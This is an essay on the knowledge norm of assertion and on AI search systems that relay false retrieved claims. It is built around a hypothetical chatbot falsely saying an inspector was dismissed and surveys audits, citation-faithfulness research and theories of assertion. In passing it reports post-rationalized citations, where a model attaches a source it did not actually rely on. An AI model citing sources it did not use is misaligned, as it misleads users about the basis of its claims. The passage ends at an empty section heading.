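# The knowledge norm of assertion and AI systems that relay retrieved content

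## When a model repeats a false claim it has retrieved

A retrieval-augmented system is a language model that searches for documents, usually on the web, and writes its answer from them. Most people encounter one at the top of a search page. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that its Gemini model writes above the ordinary results, have 2.5 billion monthly users according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical information in them. Retrieval gives a model information that its training lacked, but also other people's mistakes. When a system repeats one of these mistakes, it is not obvious what sort of act, if any, it has performed. Philosophers of language have argued since the 1990s about what a speaker needs before asserting something, and much of the debate concerns the knowledge norm, the rule that one must assert a claim only if one knows it. Journalists and courts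 have dealt for much longer with people who pass on what somebody else said.

### The Reyes case

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why the bridge inspector Anna Reyes left her post. The model searches, finds an article in a newspaper called the Gazette, and answers, "She was dismissed for falsifying inspection records." The article does say this, but the claim is false. Reyes retired, and the reporter confused her with another inspector, who had falsified records and lost his job. The model can rely only on text, since it has no access to Reyes, her employer or the personnel files.

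The model's answer is a flat assertion, a sentence with no hedge ("probably", "I could not confirm this") and no attribution. If the model had written "The Gazette reports that she was dismissed", that would have been a true attributed report, since the Gazette did report it.

Five versions of the case differ in the information available to the model, including its trained-in information. This is whatever the model can state from its training without retrieved documents.

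| Variant | What the search returns | Trained-in information about her departure |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable source | The Gazette article, and nothing that contradicts it | None |
| Weak source | One anonymous blog post with the same accusation | None |
| Contradicted source | The Gazette article, and a second page according to which she retired | None |
| Conflict with training | The Gazette article | She retired |
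| Unsupported addition | Pages about Reyes and about the other inspector, none of which mentions misconduct by Reyes | None |

The user reads the same false sentence each time. The unsupported addition and the reliable-source variant differ only in whether the model or the reporter mistook two people for one. AI systems do make this kind of mistake. PPC Land (2026), drawing on CBC News, describes an AI Overview that announced the closing of an Ontario restaurant after Google confused it with an Illinois bakery of the same name, which really was closing. The restaurant's owner campaigned online against the rumour, but customers still emailed, called and came in to ask. A false accusation against a named person can do worse damage. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has sued Google over an AI summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender and, according to the OECD's *Canadian Musician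 Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026), led to the cancellation of a concert.

### How the system arrives at its answer

OpenAI's developer guide *Web search* describes search as a tool that the model may or may not use, depending on the prompt. If the model searches, it typically rewrites the user's question into its own queries. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. The first query might be "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", followed by narrower ones once the first results are in. The wording of a query can affect which pages the model finds. "Anna Reyes bridge inspector dismissed" will tend to bring up pages about dismissals, whereas "Anna Reyes bridge inspector retirement" might have found the correct page.

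The search system then ranks the results. OpenAI says its ranking uses several factors and is meant to help users find relevant and reliable information. A high rank is therefore some evidence in favour of a page in general, but no one has checked what the Gazette printed about Reyes. The model can open a page from the list or search within it, and the system then adds text from the results to the model's input, alongside the user's question. Developers can set how much of this text the model receives. A low setting could easily leave out the second page in the contradicted-source variant, and the model would then be in the same position as in the reliable-source variant, although the correction was one result further down.

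The model now writes the answer word by word. Both the retrieved text and the model's training influence each word, and nothing in this step separates their influence or compares the claim with anything other than text. The answer includes citations, by default as inline links. OpenAI also offers developers a full list of the pages the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. A page on Reyes's retirement might therefore appear in the full list without being cited near the sentence about her dismissal.

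OpenAI warns users that search results and citations can be "incomplete, outdated, or incorrect", and advises them to open a cited source to check that it supports the answer. That advice works well against the unsupported addition, because the user will look for the accusation and fail to find it. In the reliable-source variant it backfires. The user opens the Gazette, finds the accusation in print, and comes away more convinced than before. (OpenAI's further advice, to use an authoritative source when accuracy matters, does not help much either if the Gazette is the authoritative source.)

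A citation can also mislead about where a statement came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two properties that earlier work had conflated. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on that document to produce it. A model can instead produce a statement from its training and attach a document that happens to match, a practice called post-rationalization. The paper found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) added a control to an existing method and put the rate at roughly one citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. Search agents trained with rewards for correct answers did no better than the model they started from. Neither paper's figure is negligible, and the gap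 between them suggests that the rate depends heavily on the model, the questions and the method of measurement.

### Faithfulness and truth

Most discussion of these systems uses "faithful" in a simpler sense that concerns only content. In this sense, an answer is faithful if it gives what the retrieved source contains and adds nothing. Whether the answer is true depends on what happened to Anna Reyes. In the reliable-source variant, the answer is faithful but false. If the model in the conflict-with-training variant had ignored the Gazette and answered that she retired, its answer would have been unfaithful but true. The unsupported addition is both unfaithful and false. The contradicted-source answer is harder to classify because it is faithful to one of the two pages the model had and omits the other.

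Audits of real systems also find that accuracy and support from the cited pages don't always go together. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu and Iqbal (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries over 40 days and broke the resulting summaries into 98,020 claims. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims, and the quality of the sources had little to do with how faithfully the summaries represented them. The AI company Oumi found AI Overviews accurate about nine times in ten. But The Decoder reports that 56% of the accurate answers were not fully backed by the linked pages when Google used Gemini 3, up from 37% with Gemini 2. According to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*, Google replied that the benchmark behind Oumi's test contains flaws and inaccurate data, an objection that would affect the accuracy figure more than the comparison of answers with links. The 56% figure doesn't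 conflict with Xu and Iqbal's 11%, because it counts whole answers rather than single claims. If every answer made six claims, each with an independent 11% chance of lacking support, about half of the answers would contain at least one unsupported claim.

Faithfulness scores do not measure truth, and some do not even measure faithfulness very well. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used an automatic test that counts an answer as faithful if it contains no claim that contradicts the retrieved text. Systems with retrieval scored between 0.893 and 0.902. A system with no retrieved text scored 0.978, since there was nothing for its answers to contradict. The false answer about Reyes would pass this test in the reliable-source variant. It might also pass if the model had added the claim without support, provided that none of the pages denies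 that she did anything wrong.

Engineers have to decide what a system should do when its documents contradict its training. According to *FaithfulRAG* (2025), the usual methods for keeping a model faithful to its documents suppress what it learned in training, often increasing the risk that it misreads the documents. The paper's own method has the model identify the conflicting facts and reason about them before it answers. *When Context Misleads* (2026) proposes weighing the user's prompt, the retrieved text and the model's memory according to what the user is asking for, rather than always trusting or always distrusting retrieved text. In the conflict-with-training variant, a system that always follows its documents repeats the Gazette's mistake. Always relying on training would give the right answer about Reyes but cause errors wherever the world has changed since the training ended.

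### Assertion, sincerity and negligence

To assert something is to present it as true and to become answerable for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* traces the second condition to C. S. Peirce, who held that an assertion exposes the speaker to penalties if the claim is false, unless the speaker has "a definite and sufficient excuse". *The definition of assertion* (Marsili 2024) argues that a speaker can commit to a claim without asserting it, and that asserting it requires making that commitment by explicitly presenting the claim as true. If a clerk at the bridge authority tells a caller that Reyes was dismissed, and this is wrong, the caller may later complain to the clerk. If the clerk only wonders aloud whether she was dismissed, the caller has much less to complain about.

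An assertion is sincere if the speaker believes it. Lying is a form of insincerity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition, which has four conditions. The speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. Marsili (2017), in *You don't say!*, drops the intention to deceive and defines a lie as an insincere assertion. On the traditional definition, the statement need not be false. Suppose someone read the Gazette, believed it, and, to protect Reyes's reputation, told a friend that she had retired. That person would be lying, even though Reyes did retire.

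In an honest error, the speaker believes the claim and has taken reasonable care over it, but is wrong. A neighbour who reads the Gazette's false story about Reyes at breakfast and repeats it at lunch has probably made one. A negligent falsehood is a false statement that the speaker could and should have found too likely to be false to assert. If the neighbour had also heard from Reyes's sister that Reyes had retired, and repeated the story without reconsidering it, he might be sincere but still at fault for not taking enough care.

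The definitions of sincerity and lying rely on belief, and it is disputed whether a language model has any. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) tries to avoid this question. It calls a system honest if it states only what it believes, and truthful if it states only what is true (or nearly so, since perfection is out of reach). One can check truthfulness without looking inside the system. The paper also redefines a lie, for AI, as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no pressure towards truth, which requires neither belief nor intention. Nothing in the Reyes case looks like a lie in that sense. The variant in which the retrieved claim conflicts with the model's training comes nearest to a lie on the traditional definition, and then only if trained-in information counts as belief and the model intends to deceive the user.

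### Three possible verdicts

One verdict on the model's answer is that it was a sincere assertion. Since a sincere speaker can still be careless, this has to mean that the model made an honest error, in good faith and with adequate care. Standards of honesty then apply to the model, and it has met them. It should withdraw the claim when someone shows that it is false. If a user asks for its grounds before then, it may point to the Gazette. On John MacFarlane's account of assertion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a speaker may sometimes leave the defense of a claim to the person whose testimony the speaker relied on. The provider, the company that runs the system, would owe Reyes a correction but would have no particular reason to change how the model handles similar questions.

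To call the model's speech negligent is to accept that it made a claim and to say that it should not have made it in that form. It should have searched further, named the Gazette, hedged, or left the accusation out. The provider then has to repair a defect and may have to answer for damage. Evans and colleagues trace falsehoods to developers who build systems that do not robustly aim at truth, to principals who instruct a system badly, and to outside sources that mislead it. They think a falsehood that is the fault of an outside source was probably not negligent and calls for no sanction. But they also say that negligence depends on what information the system had access to, which differs from one variant to the next.

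The remaining possibility is that the model was a conduit, carrying another speaker's words without saying anything itself, as a telephone line does. On this view, only the Gazette's reporter made an assertion. The model could transmit the claim about Reyes accurately or inaccurately, but it could not be honest or dishonest about her, and her complaint would be against the newspaper. The provider would be responsible at most for choosing the source and for copying errors. Search companies have long found a view like this useful. A Columbia study reported by Fortune (2025) calls the traditional search engine an intermediary that guides users to other people's pages, and contrasts it with generative tools, which "parse and repackage information themselves".

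A model is a conduit only if it relays an earlier speaker's words. The unsupported addition has no earlier speaker, and a sentence that the model produced from its training and cited to the Gazette afterwards did not come from the Gazette either. A company might be responsible for putting a sentence in front of the public even if its model, strictly speaking, asserted nothing, so a verdict on the model does not settle what its provider must answer for. The Australian research centre ADM+S reports that a court in Munich held Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, although Google has long denied that it is a "publisher".

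## Whether an AI system can assert anything

The knowledge norm applies to assertions, so a model that asserts nothing cannot break it. Some philosophers hold that nobody can make an assertion unless the norm of assertion is in force, just as nobody can play chess unless the rules of chess are. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give the example of ants that happen to spell out a sentence in the sand. If the sentence were "Anna Reyes was dismissed", it would be false, but nobody would accuse the ants of careless speech. Whether the model that answered from the Gazette is like the ants depends on what a speaker needs in order to assert something.

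### Why a chatbot might count as a speaker

Chatbots do several things that ants do not. Their output is informative often enough for people to rely on it, which is partly why they remain in use. They also appear to switch between kinds of speech. Users do not complain that the events in a short story they asked for never happened, but a false answer to a factual question is a recognised fault. Chatbots also respond to challenges much as someone who has made a claim would. If the user asks why a chatbot says that Reyes was dismissed, it can give reasons, and it will often withdraw the claim when the user shows it that she retired. Williams and Bayne think this makes a good initial case that chatbots can make assertions, though not a proof.

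Other writers go further. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a model that gives the time of a meeting without access to a calendar, and it treats the sentence as an assertion that claims knowledge. This description fits the unsupported addition better than the reliable-source variant, in which the model at least has the Gazette. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever argue from observations of ChatGPT, and from assumptions about how mental capacities are connected, that it is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. Anyone who accepts that conclusion will have little trouble accepting that ChatGPT can assert things. Cappelen and Dever had earlier suggested that existing theories of assertion are modelled too closely on human beings. Williams and Bayne reply that someone would have to work out the revised theory and then show that it is better than the existing ones.

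The traditional objections concern the speaker's mind. A person who reads out a sentence to test a microphone has not asserted it, and many accounts explain this by requiring an asserter to understand the sentence and be capable of believing it. Paul Grice's account also requires the speaker to intend that the hearer form a belief, partly by recognising that intention. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* raises a more basic objection, denying that the model's sentences mean anything. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) defends the opposite view, that the sentences have meaning through ordinary linguistic conventions and their causal history, but stresses that this is a low bar and does not imply that the chatbot means what it says or has any mental states. For Reyes, meeting that bar is enough to make the sentence a false accusation, but it does not show that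 anyone has made the accusation.

### Function and sanctions

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, rest their case against chatbot assertion on its social side. With the detail that Williams and Bayne report, the argument runs as follows:

1. An entity can make assertions only if its outputs have a descriptive function, which is roughly the function of being true or informative.
2. It can make assertions only if the agents it deals with can sanction it.
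3. They can sanction it only if they keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for it.
4. Nothing is good or bad for current language models.
5. Therefore, current language models cannot make assertions.

A model trained only to predict the next word fails the first condition, because the only function of its outputs is to be statistically probable. If developers train it further by rewarding answers that are correct or grounded (supported by sources), its outputs may acquire the function of being true or informative. Butlin and Viebahn allow that some systems meet the first condition in this way.

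However, a system built to answer from sources may be trained only for groundedness, which is different from correctness. Suppose its developers rewarded every answer that the retrieved documents support. In the reliable-source variant, this training would favor "She was dismissed" even though Reyes retired. One could then object that the sentence has the function of describing the Gazette article and not Reyes. A natural reply is that developers reward agreement with sources because sources are mostly right, so the sentence still has the further function of informing people about the world. That seems correct for a search product, since few people who ask why an inspector left her post want to know only what some article contains. But the reply depends on the product's purpose, and it would not hold for a tool that summarizes documents for a fact-checker.

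The requirement of sanctions comes from the idea that assertion is a social practice governed by norms. Users can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human feedback makes a model's dispositions sensitive to how people assess it. Both points are weaker when the model relays a source. A user who learns the truth about Reyes may think less of the Gazette but not of the model. A complaint made in one conversation will affect others only if the provider acts on it.

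According to Butlin and Viebahn, current systems lack an interest in their own credibility. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy and it responds, but it still makes no assertions, because a bad record does not harm it. Tuning a model for groundedness changes what its outputs are for but does not give it interests. Better sources would improve the model as an instrument without bringing it closer to being a speaker. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* similarly holds that people who assert something in public should stake some reputation on it.

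The thermometer example does not show that assertion requires interests. A thermometer has no interests, but as Williams and Bayne point out, it also cannot defend or explain its readings, or switch to asking a question or telling a story. Any of these gaps might be why it seems wrong to say that it asserts. The intuition begins to weaken when one imagines a thermometer with all the other abilities. Young children are a further difficulty for that claim, because there is no robust sense in which losing credibility is bad for them either.

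Even if interests are necessary, models may not always lack them. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that to have interests, a system would probably need to be conscious or to care about some features of itself or its surroundings. Butlin's PhilPeople page lists a co-authored report on the realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and so have interests of their own. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a model would not become answerable simply by having interests, because standing in a normative practice is something people confer when they keep score of one another's commitments, not a capacity a system could acquire.

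### The argument from respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also denies that current models assert, but on moral grounds. He uses "assertion" in a technical sense, for speech that transmits knowledge in an especially direct way as part of a joint inquiry. In outline:

1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect for the other party.
2. Current language models cannot have discursive respect.
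3. So they cannot speak cooperatively.
4. An asserter must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
5. Passing on knowledge in that way depends on being able to speak cooperatively.
6. So current language models cannot assert.

Discursive respect is a disposition to give the other person's conversational goal its proper weight in deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. Almotahari takes the idea of cooperation from Grice, for whom speakers should be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Someone might object that this is a thin sort of cooperation, which has little to do with respect in the moral sense. Almotahari answers with a lost traveller at a railway station. If he asks her whether she needs help, and then, when she begins to explain, says that he was only curious and walks off, he has broken something like an agreement. (Grice himself was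 attracted by the comparison with a contract.)

Almotahari argues for the second premise indirectly. In a joint activity that depends on cooperation, a person who receives respect and does not return it is free riding. If a model had discursive respect for its users, they would therefore owe it the same. But a user who closes the browser tab while the model is still answering owes it no apology, so Almotahari concludes that the model has no such respect for its users. Some people feel that they should be polite to chatbots, which he compares to the discomfort of players whose video game rewards cruelty to a virtual dog. The players know that the dog is not real, but the pretence still affects their feelings.

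This inference has a gap, because users might owe the model nothing simply because no one can treat it unfairly, rather than because it lacks respect for them. Almotahari suggests that people owe discursive respect only to creatures that disrespect could harm. But his definition of respect mentions only a disposition to weigh someone's goal and act on it, and a thing could presumably have that disposition, or something close to it, even if disrespect could not harm it. He would answer that whatever plays the role of respect in conversation must also create a duty to return it. In that case, "respect" means more than a disposition to get things right for the hearer, and it is less obvious that a speaker needs it to pass on knowledge.

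Almotahari's treatment of children adds to the difficulty. He allows that an adult can have discursive respect for a very young child who owes none in return, because the adult has greater cognitive ability and takes on more of the work. A model with far more knowledge than its user might be in a position similar to the adult's. Almotahari could reply that talk with small children is not cooperative conversation in Grice's sense, but then the lack of a duty would no longer show a lack of respect.

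He also argues more directly for the second premise. Developers train models to produce plausible continuations without regard to truth, and such indifference is incompatible with respect for the hearer. The argument is weaker for a system tuned for correctness or groundedness.

One objection to the remaining premises is that a very accurate model could transmit knowledge whether or not it respected anyone. Almotahari accepts that it could, but says it would do so by reliable signalling, roughly as macaques do with their calls. In his view, very young children make assertions only in a colloquial sense, and he does not object to saying that models do so in that sense too. The argument is therefore of limited use to someone who wants to excuse the model, because it shows at most that the sentence about Reyes was not an assertion of one special kind. It leaves open whether a norm applies to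 declarative speech more broadly.

### Proxies and pretence

If the model does not assert, perhaps someone else asserts through it. Philip Nickel proposed in 2013 that responsibility for artificial speech lies with persons or companies, or with nobody. He compares this to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She speaks the words, but the request is his. On this proxy view, the model would have spoken for its provider.

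Williams and Bayne reject the view, first because a typical chatbot answer has no clear principal, the person or body for whom the proxy speaks. The father knew what he wanted from the shop, but it may be that nobody at the provider has heard of Anna Reyes. A police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines is a better candidate for a principal, because it endorses in advance whatever the system issues. But a provider that warns its users to check the answers has hardly endorsed them all in advance.

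Their other objection comes from Butlin and Viebahn. A proxy that only reads out a script is at best a conduit, and a chatbot that chooses its queries and composes its answer appears to do more than that. A proxy with freedom to interpret the principal makes its own assertions about what the principal believes, which requires the abilities that sceptics deny to chatbots. A chatbot acting as this kind of proxy would also be making the odd assertion that the provider believes Reyes was dismissed.

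Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, accepts the proxy view for purchases. If a customer orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. But if a future Alexa that learns from its owner wrongly says that the sun is shining, he thinks it would be inappropriate to hold Amazon to that statement. An assertion makes the speaker answerable to a particular hearer, and here nobody seems to be. Löhr concludes that people must either broaden their notion of responsibility to include some chatbots, or accept that chatbots do not speak and that we have no language for what they do. He prefers the first option. His argument relies heavily on the assistant continuing to learn outside the company's control, so it is weaker for a search service, whose provider can change the ranking of sources or suppress an answer about Reyes after a complaint.

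Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, proposes that nobody asserts anything when a chatbot produces text, and that users engage in make-believe. A child can similarly pretend that a cardboard box is a fire engine without believing that it is one. On Mallory's view, the chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but have meaning within the fiction, and users can still learn about the world from them, as they do from scientific instruments.

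Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism puts a chatbot on the same level as a pocket calculator. Mallory considers the chatbot only a more effective prop, but Williams and Bayne think it is closer than a calculator to human linguistic agency, in substance as well as appearance. The Reyes case raises another problem for fictionalism. The user may be pretending that a speaker is present, but the pretence has led them to actually believe that Reyes, a real person, falsified records. Any account of what went wrong has to start with that belief.

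### Proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne begin their own proposal with toddlers. When a small child is asked what she did today and says "zoo!", her parents learn where she went, but it is unclear whether she has asserted that she went there. She may only partly understand her words, and she has little grasp of what her listeners know or of the norms that govern claims. Williams and Bayne call such a child a proto-asserter. She has some features of an asserter, or has them only to a limited degree, as a child who manages a few steps is on the way to walking.

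Williams and Bayne argue that most objections to chatbot assertion show only that chatbots have some relevant feature partially. People blind from birth can partly understand "red" through its links with other words, and a model might do the same. In two models of the LLaMA family, researchers found directions in the internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along these directions, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. This is some evidence of states that resemble beliefs. There was weaker evidence that models could reason about other minds, and models performed unreliably on the harder tests. These studies date from 2024 or earlier, and Williams and Bayne accept that later findings could overturn their verdict on particular systems.

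Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, who defend a proxy view, doubt that speech acts can come in degrees, since one either promises or does not. That is plausible for an adult's promise, but it implies that a child begins to assert at a precise point, and nobody has found one. A more practical worry is that proto-assertion has no norm of its own. Adults correct a toddler who calls a rhinoceros a dinosaur, but they would not accuse her of negligence. Williams and Bayne say that people may assess chatbots against the norms of assertion, and that some chatbots may respond properly to correction. This permits criticism of the sentence about Reyes, but leaves open whether the model has broken the knowledge norm or only fallen short of a standard that does not yet fully apply to it.

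### Who has said that Reyes was dismissed

In the reliable-source variant, the Gazette's reporter asserted the claim to the newspaper's readers. The views differ on whether anyone has asserted it to the chatbot's user.

| View | Who has told the user that Reyes was dismissed? |
|---|---|
| Cappelen and Dever | The model, as a full linguistic agent |
| Williams and Bayne | The model has proto-asserted it |
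| Butlin and Viebahn | Not the model; a person or company has only if it used the model as its proxy |
| Almotahari | Not the model, which at most gives a signal |
| Proxy view | The provider, if it stands behind the answer |
| Löhr | The model, provided that people broaden their notion of responsibility |
| Mallory | A speaker who exists only in the user's make-believe |

The reporter did not send the model to speak for the Gazette and did not choose its words, so comparisons with the father's errand and the reading of a script give no good reason to use the reporter to fill the gaps. Whether a relay can carry an earlier assertion to a new audience depends on the difference between asserting something and reporting that someone else asserted it.

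### Norms without an asserter

Even if the sceptics are right, people can hold the model's sentence to a standard, just as a clock can be wrong without having asserted the time. For instance, the answer about Reyes fails Evans and colleagues' standard of truthfulness whether or not the model has beliefs.

Another option is to give the model's act a norm of its own. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) does this for reading aloud: a reader must say what is printed, regardless of what the reader knows. If answering from sources were like reading aloud, the reliable-source answer would be faultless and the unsupported addition would clearly violate the norm. However, an audience usually knows that a reader is reading, whereas the flat sentence "She was dismissed" is not presented as the content of an article, even with a link after it.

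The knowledge norm is harder to transfer because it refers to a speaker who knows. One could ask whether a person who had only the retrieved pages and the model's trained-in information would know that Reyes was dismissed. That person would not know it, because it is false, but might well reasonably believe it, in which case the same output would pass a standard that required only reasonable belief. Without an asserter, the choice between these standards has to be justified by how people rely on the answers, which they read as if someone had made a claim, rather than by the nature of assertion.

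Applying the knowledge norm directly to the provider would be absurd, because the provider's staff know nothing about most of what the system tells people and the norm would therefore forbid nearly every answer, including the true ones. A workable rule for providers would cover the system's design. It would specify how much support the system must have before it states an accusation without qualification, and what it should do when it has less. Such a rule is closer to a duty of care than to a norm of assertion, and a provider could satisfy it and still put out a false sentence about Reyes.

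The fallback does leave out an asserter's obligation to the hearer to defend or retract a claim, since a defective instrument has no obligations. But the interests and vulnerability that Butlin and Viebahn and Almotahari find missing in AI systems don't affect how well the Gazette supports the accusation. If a later model had both and relayed the same article in the same words, the user would have no better reason to believe the accusation, and the damage to Reyes would be the same.

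## Reporting, quoting and summarizing compared with asserting

The statement that the Gazette said Reyes was dismissed is a claim about the newspaper, and it can be true even if Reyes was not dismissed. This is the situation in the reliable-source variant, so the model's answer there is true if it only reports what the Gazette printed and false if it asserts that Reyes was dismissed. English has several forms between a quotation and a flat assertion, and a chatbot can use any of them.

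### Six ways to answer the user

A speaker who quotes the Gazette directly commits to its having printed those exact words. An attributed report commits the speaker only to the Gazette's having said something with that content, so "faking" could replace "falsifying" without making the report wrong. The attribution can also come last, as in "She was dismissed, the Gazette reports", where the accusation is a complete sentence before the source is named. If a summary names its source only once, in a heading, the sentences under it look just like flat assertions. A flat sentence with a citation link identifies its source only through the link, and without the link the answer doesn't identify the source at all.

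One way to tell these forms apart is to ask what would adequately answer the question "How do you know?" A speaker who has said "The Gazette reports that she was dismissed" need only show the hearer the article. If the speaker has said "She was dismissed", the hearer may see the article and still fairly ask how the reporter found out. It also helps to ask whom a hearer contradicts by replying "That's false", and what the speaker has to take back on learning that Reyes retired.

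| Form | The answer about Reyes | What settles "How do you know?" | Whom "That's false" contradicts | What the speaker must take back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct quotation | The Gazette wrote: "Reyes was dismissed for falsifying inspection records." | The printed words | The Gazette | The suggested answer, but not the quotation |
| Attributed report | The Gazette reports that she was dismissed for falsifying inspection records. | The article | The Gazette | The suggested answer, but not the report |
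| Trailing attribution | She was dismissed for falsifying inspection records, the Gazette reports. | The article, and perhaps some reason to trust it | The Gazette, and to some extent the speaker | The suggested answer, and arguably the accusation |
| Summary under a heading | *What the Gazette article says:* She was dismissed for falsifying inspection records. | The article | The Gazette | The suggested answer, but not the summary |
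| Flat sentence with a link | She was dismissed for falsifying inspection records. (Link to the Gazette) | The article, and some reason to trust it | The speaker | The accusation |
| Flat sentence without a link | She was dismissed for falsifying inspection records. | Some reason to believe the accusation | The speaker | The accusation |

The entries for the linked sentence are open to dispute, and most of the argument about AI answers depends on them. The summary's entries apply only while the reader can see the heading. If the user copies one sentence of the summary into an email, it becomes a flat assertion. The heading must also name the source for the sentences under it to count as summary rather than assertion. "AI Overview", the label above Google's summaries, identifies the kind of text but not whose claims it contains.

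Moore's paradox provides a further test. G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could well be true but is absurd to assert. "She was dismissed, but I don't believe it" is absurd in the same way, and adding a source link after "dismissed" does not seem to help. "The Gazette reports that she was dismissed, but I don't believe it" makes sense. *Assertion and Belief* gave twelve language models sentences like Moore's and asked whether the speaker made sense. The models accepted the sentence far more often when the speaker was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet than when she was asserting it, by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning switched on and 40 without. Their verdicts therefore follow the difference between saying words and asserting them, although their reasoning traces suggest that they were applying a remembered rule about the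 paradox, not working out what the speaker believed.

### Reporting verbs as evidence

In the table, the speaker of an attributed report takes back a "suggested answer" even though the report was true. Linguistic work on verbs such as "say", "think" and "hear" explains why. In *Observations on Embedding Verbs, Evidentiality, and Presupposition*, Simons (2007) considers someone who asks who Louise was with last night and is told, "Henry said that she was with Bill." The question was about Louise, so the reply is relevant only if what Henry said bears on who she was with. Simons calls the proposition that makes an utterance relevant its main point. Here the main point is that Louise was with Bill, and "Henry said" is an evidential, an expression that gives the source of a claim or indicates how reliable it is. If the question had been about Henry, the main point could have been that he said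 this.

An earlier linguist, Joan Hooper, held that speakers assert the embedded clause in such cases. Simons disagrees, because assertion commits a speaker fully and speakers often use an evidential to signal less than full commitment. She supports this with the way people object. Suppose B explains Louise's absence from meetings by saying, "Henry thinks that she's left town." If C replies that she hasn't, having seen her in the supermarket, C rejects the explanation but does not deny B's claim. C would deny that claim by replying that Henry doesn't think she's left town.

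On this account, a model that says "The Gazette reports that she was dismissed" asserts only something about the Gazette, but it offers the dismissal as the answer to the user's question. It can therefore say something true and still give the wrong answer. The model also implies that the source is worth listening to. Simons notes that "Henry dreamt that she was with Bill" is an odd reply, since dreams are poor evidence (unless Henry is a seer). Similarly, a model in the weak-source variant that answers "An anonymous blog post says that she was dismissed" treats the post as some evidence. If the post is worthless as evidence, attributing the claim to it does not fully excuse the model for mentioning it.

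The choice of verb matters too. "Discover", "learn" and "find out" are factive, which in Simons's usage means that a plain sentence with the verb entails the clause that follows it. One can say that Henry falsely said that Louise failed calculus, but not that he incorrectly realized it. "The Gazette found out that she was dismissed" looks like an attributed report, but it is false if she was not dismissed. A model that replaces "reports" with "found out" for variety therefore makes the accusation itself. In two large experiments on which sentences people find acceptable, *Evidential meaning of English clause-embedding verbs* found that non-factive verbs work best as evidentials, which introduce a source, as Simons had observed, but that even strongly factive verbs can do this in favourable contexts.

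Trailing attribution, as in "Louise was with Bill, Henry said", is harder to classify. Simons thinks it clear that the main point of this sentence is the clause about Louise, and *Evidentiality and German Attitude Verbs* likewise treats the verb as an evidential parenthesis. But linguists have not settled how the two parts fit together grammatically. "The Gazette reports that she was dismissed, but the Gazette is wrong" sounds natural, whereas "She was dismissed, the Gazette reports, but the Gazette is wrong" makes the speaker seem to change their mind mid-sentence. This suggests that trailing attribution commits the speaker somewhat more strongly than an ordinary attributed report does, though less strongly than simply saying "She was dismissed."

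### Animator, author and principal

The sociologist Erving Goffman (1981), in *Forms of Talk*, argued that the word "speaker" conflates three roles. The animator produces the sounds. The author chooses the sentiments and the words. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to their content. In ordinary conversation one person usually fills all three roles, but in other settings different people often fill them. A clerk who reads out a witness's deposition is only its animator. When an interpreter translates a politician's speech, the politician is the principal, although a speechwriter may have written the original and the interpreter chooses the words the audience hears.

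Goffman also observed that speakers can embed other speakers in what they say. In "The Gazette reports that she was dismissed", the model composes a sentence about the newspaper, and the Gazette is the principal of the embedded accusation. If the model quotes the article directly, the newspaper's reporter is also the author of the quoted words. In "She was dismissed", the model has chosen the words and nothing in the sentence points to another principal. Goffman was writing about people, but even if a model cannot be a principal, that does not make the Gazette the principal of the unattributed sentence.

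A bare sentence can be a quotation or a report. If someone asks exactly what a person said, listeners understand the reply "Shut the window" as a quotation, not an order. Likewise, if the user had asked what the Gazette says about Reyes, "She was dismissed" would have been a report with its attribution left out. Whether a sentence is an assertion or a report therefore depends on the question it answers as well as its form.

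Attribution doesn't make a speaker neutral, either. *Interactive Footing* (2007) analyses a story in which a woman named Ann quotes her husband, Don, and at the same time takes a stance towards what he did by saying those words. Interviewers use attribution more deliberately. Open University teaching material examines Martin Bashir's questions to Diana, Princess of Wales, which he introduced with phrases such as "It has been suggested in some newspapers". This let him raise a painful subject while keeping what the material calls "attributional distance". A speaker could spread the accusation against Reyes in the same way. Some legal systems protect neutral reporting of newsworthy accusations, but only under certain conditions.

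### Whether a link turns an answer into a report

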